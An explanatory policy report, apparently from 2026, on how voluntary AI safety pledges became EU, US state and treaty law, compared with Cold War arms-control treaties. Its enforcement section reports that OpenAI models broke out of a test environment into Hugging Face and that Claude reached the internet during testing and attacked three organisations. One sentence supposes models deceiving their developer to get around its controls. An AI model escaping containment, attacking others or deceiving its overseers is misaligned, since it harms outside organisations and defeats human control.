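The Act bans a few uses of AI outright and puts strict duties on "high-risk" ones. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Every developer of such a model must have a copyright policy, and most must document the model. If the model poses "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations,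 a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

Engineers need more guidance than the word "adequate" provides. Guidelines from the Commission specify which models and companies the duties cover, and a code of practice describes how to meet them. Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write to accompany a law, should eventually replace the code. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* points out that the Act relies heavily on such standards.

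In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write that a company's cybersecurity must be able to keep out a team of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and start with no access to the company. This is detailed enough that a company could test its defences by hiring such a team. The standard covers only attackers who don't work for a state, so companies have to decide for themselves how far to prepare for a foreign intelligence service.

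### Four versions of the Code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write the Code. More than 1,000 stakeholders took part (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final text, but it came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

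The table follows two provisions, the list of risks that every signatory must assess and the promise of outside evaluation.

| Version | Risks that signatories must assess | Outside evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the Commission's AI Office |
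| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Five: automated AI research becomes part of "loss of human oversight" | The company's report on the model includes reports from external assessors who reviewed it before deployment |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Four: discrimination leaves the mandatory list | Independent outside experts evaluate the model, and companies have fewer ways to opt out |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | Four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Independent evaluators test the model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the company can't find qualified evaluators |

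The clearest loss is in protection against discrimination. The European Commission's first draft and its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) both required companies to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The final text includes "non-discrimination", along with the environment and "non-human welfare", in a long list of examples that companies draw on when they compile further risks of their own. If thousands of employers used a model that ranked applicants with foreign names lower, the first two drafts would have required the developer to assess that danger. Under the final Code, the developer has to consider discrimination but may conclude that the problem isn't systemic and assess it no further.

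There is a reasonable case for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, but weak models discriminate too, and the Act's high-risk rules separately cover hiring software. However, the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the high-risk rules are delayed. Neither part of the Act will require anyone to check that hiring model for bias before December 2027, though ordinary discrimination law still applies to employers.

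Other entries on the list got stronger. The weapons category grew to include accidents as well as attacks. The entry on loss of control, originally one line about the "inability to control" autonomous models, became the risk that people could no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, judged the safeguards in the third draft "considerably diluted" from the first, but welcomed the change that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

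Outside evaluation was always the more ambitious provision because, as The Decoder noted of the first draft, the Act doesn't require it. Lobbyists also targeted it. The position paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* objected to provisions "beyond AI Act requirements" in general. The outside evaluation requirement survived despite talk of removing it, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

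The value of the outside-testing requirement depends on its two exemptions. To count as "similarly safe or safer", a model must score no higher than an earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not pose materially different dangers. A cheaper, smaller version of a flagship would usually qualify. A new flagship that beats the old one would not, so the exemption mostly doesn't cover the important cases. One weakness is that the earlier model can be any that went on sale before the Code came out in July 2025, even if nobody outside the company has ever tested it, provided that the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

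A company can also skip outside evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no one qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Since few organisations can test a frontier model for biological dangers, some companies may well use this exemption in good faith. A company could also write a call that nobody is likely to answer, though it would have to justify the call to the AI Office.

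When evaluators are involved, their terms are much better than anything in the White House accord. They get adequate computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The suggested minimum for most tests is 20 business days. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission.

The drafters also removed the performance indicators. One indicator in the second draft was the percentage of a company's identified risks for which it had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. This was probably a small loss, since a company could reach 100% with badly chosen levels. In the final text, companies must instead give the AI Office their full safety framework, without redactions, within five business days of confirming it or any update. Each update must come with a changelog explaining how and why the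 framework changed. xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification, and a signatory that made such changes now would have to explain them to the AI Office.

Critics of the final Code disagreed about its scope. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Axel Voss and other members of the European Parliament wrote that the Code narrowed the scope of the Act. They also objected that most developers had reportedly seen the final draft while Parliament had no say on significant changes. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, thought the Code was too prescriptive and broader than the Act.

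### What does a signature change?

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to sign the Code, and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The duties in Article 55 apply to every developer of a systemic-risk model, including Meta. Signing the Code of Practice affects how a company shows that it has met them. The Code isn't legally binding, but it is the "default and straightforward means" of demonstrating compliance (ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025)). Companies that don't sign must show compliance some other way, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information. When setting fines, the Commission must also take into account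 any commitments a company made in the Code.

The AI Office can still find that a company failed to comply with the Act even if it kept every promise in the Code, because following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Harmonised standards will offer more protection, because companies that follow them will be legally presumed to comply.

If Google released a new flagship model without outside evaluation, it would break a promise it made specifically to show compliance with Article 55, and the AI Office could use this against it. If Meta, which didn't sign the Code, did the same, the office would first have to establish that Article 55's requirement for evaluation "reflecting the state of the art" includes the use of outside evaluators. It might succeed if most of Meta's rivals were using them. But for now a developer can avoid a firm duty of outside evaluation by not signing,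 which makes outside evaluation the least binding of the Code's major provisions.

### The high-risk rules slip

The high-risk rules affect far more businesses than the rules on general-purpose models. They cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or a welfare payment, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Companies must manage risks, check their data, keep records and provide for human oversight. The duties for stand-alone AI systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

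Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality* (2026) attributes the delay to failures by the bodies responsible for making the Act work:

- The two standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, so companies had no agreed method of showing that they complied.
- Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.
- In February 2026 the Commission missed its own deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

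In the summer of 2025 the Commission promised to keep to the timetable. That November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act that it presented as simplification. Under the proposal, the rules for standalone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or equivalent guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. The rules for products would have started twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 (CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*).

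Legislators kept those two dates but made them fixed, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports. This gives companies certainty but rules out an earlier start. If the standards had been ready on 1 January 2027, the standalone rules would have applied from that July under the Commission's version, whereas under the adopted version they apply from that December regardless.

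The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July (Cooley (2026)), six days before the old deadline. Until then, careful companies had to prepare for a date that would probably move, and those that had not prepared turned out to be no worse off.

| Duties | First penalties, under the 2024 text | First penalties now | Lag from December 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
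| Prohibited uses of AI | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 20 months |
| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 32 months |
| General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged | 44 months |
| High-risk systems used on their own | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 48 months |
| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 56 months |

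Diplo reports that critics called the postponement close to a retreat, but Diplo itself attributes it to institutional failure, not a deliberate change of direction. The practical argument for delay is strong, because thousands of companies would have had to meet duties with no standards to work from, and some countries did not yet have authorities to oversee them.

But lateness alone doesn't explain the decision. The Code of Practice was late too, and the duties on general-purpose models still began on time. Those duties fall on a small number of developers under a single regulator, and the Act already gave them a year before any fines. Legislators could likewise have started the high-risk duties in August 2026 and postponed only the penalties, as South Korea did. People refused a loan by an algorithm would then have had some protection 16 months sooner, at least on paper.

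Companies contributed to the change through the AI Pact, in which businesses pledge to act on the Act's requirements before they have to. According to the European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, more than 230 companies have signed, and all of them began identifying which of their systems would probably count as high-risk. The same page lists, among the achievements of this early-compliance scheme, that the pledgers' feedback informed the Omnibus proposal to amend the Act. That doesn't show that they asked for a delay, and it was sensible to consult companies that had tried to apply the rules early.

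The Omnibus also added new prohibited uses to the Act and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

### The first enforcement test

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. South Korea's maximum fine, by comparison, is roughly $20,000.

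The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, partly to learn whether the models had hit any EU-based organisation. A spokesperson said officials were "currently assessing the replies received".

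Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess the risks from the "development", sale and use of their models, and the word "development" would have little meaning if the Act covered nothing before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

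The exemption looks weaker if the model under test was already on sale than if it was an unreleased prototype. Both companies also signed the Code, in which they accepted that they should assess risks during development, including before release. Signing doesn't extend the reach of the Act, but it makes it awkward for them to argue that nobody expected them to assess risks before release. Timing may also matter, since OpenAI's breach came before the Commission's power to fine began.

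If the research exemption covers such incidents, the EU will have an enforceable law that doesn't apply at the stage when these models caused damage. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape from testing. Settling the question would take a decision with reasons, not just an investigation, and the companies could then challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

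### A treaty with an optional method

The Framework Convention on AI is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Ten parties, including the United States, Britain and the EU, signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature (Eunews (2024)).

The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies, while the United States and some other negotiators preferred to limit it to the public sector. Article 3 settles this by treating public and private uses of AI differently. If a police force uses AI, or hires a company to run AI on its behalf, the treaty applies in full. If a bank uses AI to score its own customers, the state must still "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the treaty's purpose, but it can choose how. It may apply the treaty's principles to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures",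 and it has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

Only three parties have made such declarations, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the principles to private companies, while Ukraine opted for other appropriate measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act, so the treaty adds little to the law that companies in the EU already face. Two months later, legislators postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which were much of what the EU had told its treaty partners it would use to meet its obligations.

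The compromise made it easier for countries with very different laws to sign. It also lets one state comply by regulating its companies and another by mostly publishing guidance for them. The treaty has no court to decide whether guidance is enough.

By June 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories (Council of Europe (2026)), but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but isn't a member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will have to come from the 15 other European signatories, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the fifth ratification. If that ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would enter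 into force on 1 April 2027.

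## How did voluntary company frameworks become state law in the US, and what was dropped?

California, New York and Illinois have all made frontier AI frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Companies had published them voluntarily since 2023, which makes this the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming a binding rule. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's requirement starts a year later. Legislators in California and New York also passed bans on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but both governors stopped them.

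### The bill that Newsom vetoed

At the end of August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to:

- build in the ability to shut the model down promptly, including its training and every copy the developer controlled
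- write a safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and follow it as written
- keep the model out of use, except for training and testing, if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish the report, with redactions
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours

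The attorney general could have sued for damages and asked a court to order a developer to stop a violation. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the fine for a first violation could have reached $50 million.

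Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). California's chamber of commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main argument in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill picked out models by size and cost when a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, which could give the public "a false sense of security". But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

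### What SB 53 kept

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. In July, Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, around their emphasis on transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

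The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover their danger thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators, security of model weights and the risks from using models internally. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. The law protects employees who report dangers.

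The legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. SB 53 therefore mostly requires companies to do what the better ones already did, and lets the attorney general fine those that don't.

SB 53 dropped the duty to be able to shut a model down, the release ban, the audits and the state's right to damages under the bill. The audits may have been dropped last, since the bill tracker LegiPlex still includes them in its summary of SB 53. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

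Less obviously, SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft of a model's weights demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. SB 53 covers stolen weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models would probably be reportable under SB 53 only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

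Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies equally to SB 53, which has the same computation threshold. An efficient model trained with less than 10^26 operations is exempt however capable it is, and the revenue test leaves out well-funded start-ups. It is therefore more plausible that he signed SB 53 because its duties are lighter than because it resolved his stated objection to SB 1047. However, the law requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

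### New York signed one law and enacted another

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed in June 2025 and was much closer to SB 1047. The version that passed dropped a section on employee rights that was in the bill as introduced, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that an audit requirement also disappeared after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. Neither the text that passed in June nor the one that replaced it requires an audit.

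Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature would change it. In this common New York practice, the governor and legislative leaders agree on new wording, the governor signs the original, and the legislature passes a "chapter amendment" in the new year. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

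This amendment replaced the whole article with one largely copied from California. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after her first signature. On a literal reading, New York had the stronger law for eight days, though nobody seems to have used it.

The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with its replacement, *Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

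| | Passed in June 2025 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, or copies distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
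| Condition for release | No "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | A current disclosure statement on file and a fee paid |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Attorney general may seek them | Not mentioned |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |

The June text would have covered a start-up that had spent $2 billion on training and had nothing to sell. The replacement still requires such a start-up to report incidents and avoid false statements, but the fines for breaking those duties apply only to large developers. The same is true in California and Illinois.

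Hochul had a point about specificity, because a developer cannot easily know in advance which risks a court will find unreasonable. But the amendment could have clarified New York's standard instead of removing it. SB 1047, for example, listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its safety protocol compared with those of its rivals.

New York improved on California in one respect. A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law and can write rules, including additional reporting requirements, without new legislation.

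### Illinois brings back the auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Anthropic supported the bill, as did OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start reporting incidents and filing a disclosure statement. The duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year begin on 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* answers most of the questions that the White House accord leaves open about its auditors:

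- The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result.
- The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.
- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but few exist yet for frontier AI safety. The 2028 start gives auditors some time to write them.

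The Illinois audit is also narrower than the one in SB 1047. Illinois auditors check whether the company has met the law's transparency duties and followed its own framework. SB 1047's auditors would also have checked compliance with the release ban. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the Illinois bill, told Capitol News Illinois that a developer could do everything its framework describes and still have something risky "out in the world". He still called the law a huge step forward.

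New York may follow. A bill on third-party verification went to a state senate committee in May 2026 (FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026)).

### The Seoul promises in state law

| Seoul promise, May 2024 | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework | Required since January 2026 | Required from January 2027 | Required from January 2028 |
| Set thresholds for severe risk | Framework must describe them; the company chooses | Same | Same |
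| Hold back a model above them | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Same | Same |
| Report incidents (no specific promise in Seoul) | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Explain how outsiders check, if at all | Framework must describe it | Same | Same, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

The promise to publish a framework became law more completely than any other. California gained the power to fine a company for having no framework about 19 months after the Seoul summit. New York will gain it 31 months after the summit and Illinois 43 months after. California does not appear to have fined anyone yet.

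State laws went further than the Seoul commitments on incident reporting, and Illinois also went further on outside checks. Both measures require companies to disclose information, and legislators found such requirements much easier to pass than limits on which models a company may release.

### Can any of these laws stop a release?

All three laws enforce a company's safety commitments only indirectly, by penalising a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and a company can usually avoid the penalty. If the framework says that the company will not release a model above a certain threshold, and the company releases one anyway, the attorney general can sue. In 2024, the same breach would have had no penalty of its own.

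Three things limit it:

- The company writes the framework. In 2025 most frameworks said only that the company "may consider" a pause, or something similar, and such a company can release the model after considering it.
- The company can rewrite the framework. Suppose a model crosses a threshold on 1 March. The company raises the threshold that day, releases the model on 2 March, and has until 31 March to publish the new framework with a justification. The attorney general could argue that the old version applied until the company published its replacement, but no court has settled this.
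- The fine is small. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the laws treat as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. It could be more if a court counted several violations, and the publicity might hurt more than the money.

None of the laws expressly allows the attorney general to ask a court to block a release. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement lists only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

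Anthropic deleted its commitment to pause training eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It did not cite the law as a reason, and there is no sign that the law played a part, but California can no longer hold the company to that promise. Like deception law, these laws give developers a reason to promise less, and they set no minimum for how strict a threshold must be.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

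Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them, but its attempts have failed so far. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", to avoid "50 discordant State ones" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). The agencies would have to win in court to overturn a state law.

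Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most developed proposal in Congress on 4 June 2026. Their 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

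That reaction may have been too quick, at least for frontier models. If the draft had become law at the start of 2027, Illinois could not have required an audit before 2030, but the federal audits would have been twice as frequent and would have applied nationwide. The drawback would have been for states that wanted to pass stricter laws in the meantime. By September members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI, though McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, did not expect them to do so quickly.

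Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Democrats can block a weak standard that would cancel the state laws, and Trump can veto a strict one, which Congress could override only with two-thirds of each house. Unless the two sides make a deal, the state laws will probably stand through 2027, though court challenges could change that.

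### One light national rule?

The industry argues that companies should not face different rules in every state, and that the federal government is better placed to judge dangers such as biological weapons. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators in April that the federal government has the "resources, expertise and institutions", WTTW News reported. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as a chance to pass a light federal law that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

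Supporters of the state laws reply that there is no federal rule to defer to. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling. Newsom made the same point when he signed SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The industry's argument about expertise seems stronger than its complaint about a patchwork of state laws. A state emergency office has no classified intelligence about weapons and few people who can test a frontier model. The patchwork complaint is weak for these three laws, because they use the same computation and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York rewrote its law to match California's. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires the auditor that Illinois requires will have met most of the duties in all three states.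 OpenAI told the Illinois senators that aligned state laws could create a "de facto national direction of travel". The patchwork could become a problem if other states pass laws that differ more.

All three laws allow for a federal rule. California and New York can let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of their own. Illinois would accept federal compliance more broadly, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits at least as strict as its own.

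## How long did arms-control promises take to become treaties, and what did they lose?

The quickest arms-control promises became treaties in force within two years. The slowest took a quarter of a century, and some never took effect as treaties. The AI pledges date from 2023 at the earliest, which is too recent to show how such promises usually end. American and Soviet leaders made their arms-control promises from the late 1960s on, so most of the outcomes are known. Those promises covered weapons that each side built in secret. For a treaty, the lag is the time from the public promise to entry into force.

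### Reykjavik and the missiles it removed

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and left without an agreement. They had discussed scrapping all their ballistic missiles within ten years, but Gorbachev wanted Reagan to confine his planned space-based missile defence to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. The proposal to scrap ballistic missiles was never revived. However, they had settled a good deal on intermediate-range missiles. According to the official narrative in *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), the two sides agreed to equal worldwide ceilings of 100 warheads, with none in Europe, and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive on-site verification in principle.

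On 28 February 1987 the Soviet Union said it was ready for a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. The United States presented a draft treaty four days later. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988, less than 20 months after the Reykjavik summit.

The treaty went further than the promise, lowering the ceiling from 100 warheads to zero and widening the ban to cover all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. A complete ban was also easier to check, because any Soviet SS-20 missile an inspector came across was a violation. Under a ceiling, the inspector would have had to work out whether the missile was one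 of the permitted ones.

*On Site Inspections INF Treaty* (2019) covers five kinds of inspection. Teams counted the missiles at the start, watched their destruction, confirmed that bases had closed and made short-notice visits. They also kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk had assembled both the banned SS-20 and the still-legal SS-25 (*Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*), so the Americans there had to make sure that no SS-20s left the plant disguised as SS-25s. The two sides worked out much of the detail later. Their joint commission met 26 times in 13 years, and they amended their memorandum on inspection procedures 16 times, according to the U.S. State Department.

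The lag looks short partly because of where it starts. Talks on these missiles opened in November 1981 and stopped for more than a year after the Soviet Union walked out in 1983, as *INF Treaty* recounts. From the opening of those talks, the treaty took six and a half years. Reagan and Gorbachev also agreed at Reykjavik that each side would cut its long-range weapons to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. That promise became the START I treaty, which entered into force more than eight years later, in December 1994. The Soviet Union had broken up by then, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had to join before the treaty could take effect.

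The INF ban had no end date, but the right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

### Sixteen years over a measurement

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Although this limit was more precise than anything in most AI pledges, the treaty did not enter into force until 11 December 1990, more than 16 years later.

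The main obstacle was measuring the size of tests. Each side estimated the size of the other's tests from the seismic waves they produced, but rock in Nevada absorbs more of a blast's energy than rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A formula that worked in Nevada therefore made Soviet tests look bigger than they were. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists disagreed. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests on site, using a cable that the shock wave crushed as it spread. A new protocol in June 1990 gave both countries the right to make such measurements at tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the US Senate then approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0.

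By then there was little testing left to limit. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, and the United States stopped testing in 1992. But both governments had said they would respect the 150-kiloton limit from 1976, and they probably did, more or less, so the treaty may have done more before it was ratified than after.

A complete ban on tests has taken even longer. In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called for one by the end of 1996. Diplomats met that deadline, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It is still not in force, because all 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear reactors must ratify it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification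 in 2023.

The test ban's negotiators wanted to bind every country able to build a bomb, so they gave each of those countries a veto over whether the treaty took effect. The Framework Convention on AI needs only five ratifications, so it should enter into force much sooner, though probably without the countries whose companies lead in AI. The test ban's monitoring network already operates and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, so verification can evidently begin before a treaty takes effect if states are willing to fund it.

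### A handshake at Vladivostok

On 24 November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok to cap each side's long-range missiles and bombers at 2,400, of which no more than 1,320 could carry multiple warheads aimed at separate targets. They expected a treaty in 1975. Their officials soon disagreed about what the leaders had settled, including whether a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, counted towards the ceiling. They also disputed whether a limit on air-launched missiles with a range above 600 kilometres covered cruise missiles or only ballistic ones.

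President Carter and Brezhnev signed the resulting treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. It lowered the ceiling from 2,400 to 2,250 in a second stage but left out the Backfire. Brezhnev gave Carter a separate written statement about how many Backfires the Soviet Union would build. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to put off its vote, which never took place.

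Still, both countries broadly kept to the limits until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. It helped that each government could count the other's silos and bombers in satellite images, so it knew roughly what the other was doing without inspectors. An informal promise about something that didn't show up in those images would have been harder to trust.

### Germs without inspectors, chemicals with them

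In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and backed the aims of a British draft treaty to ban them. The draft prohibited their use and would have let a state ask the UN secretary-general to investigate an alleged attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, contained neither provision. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto.

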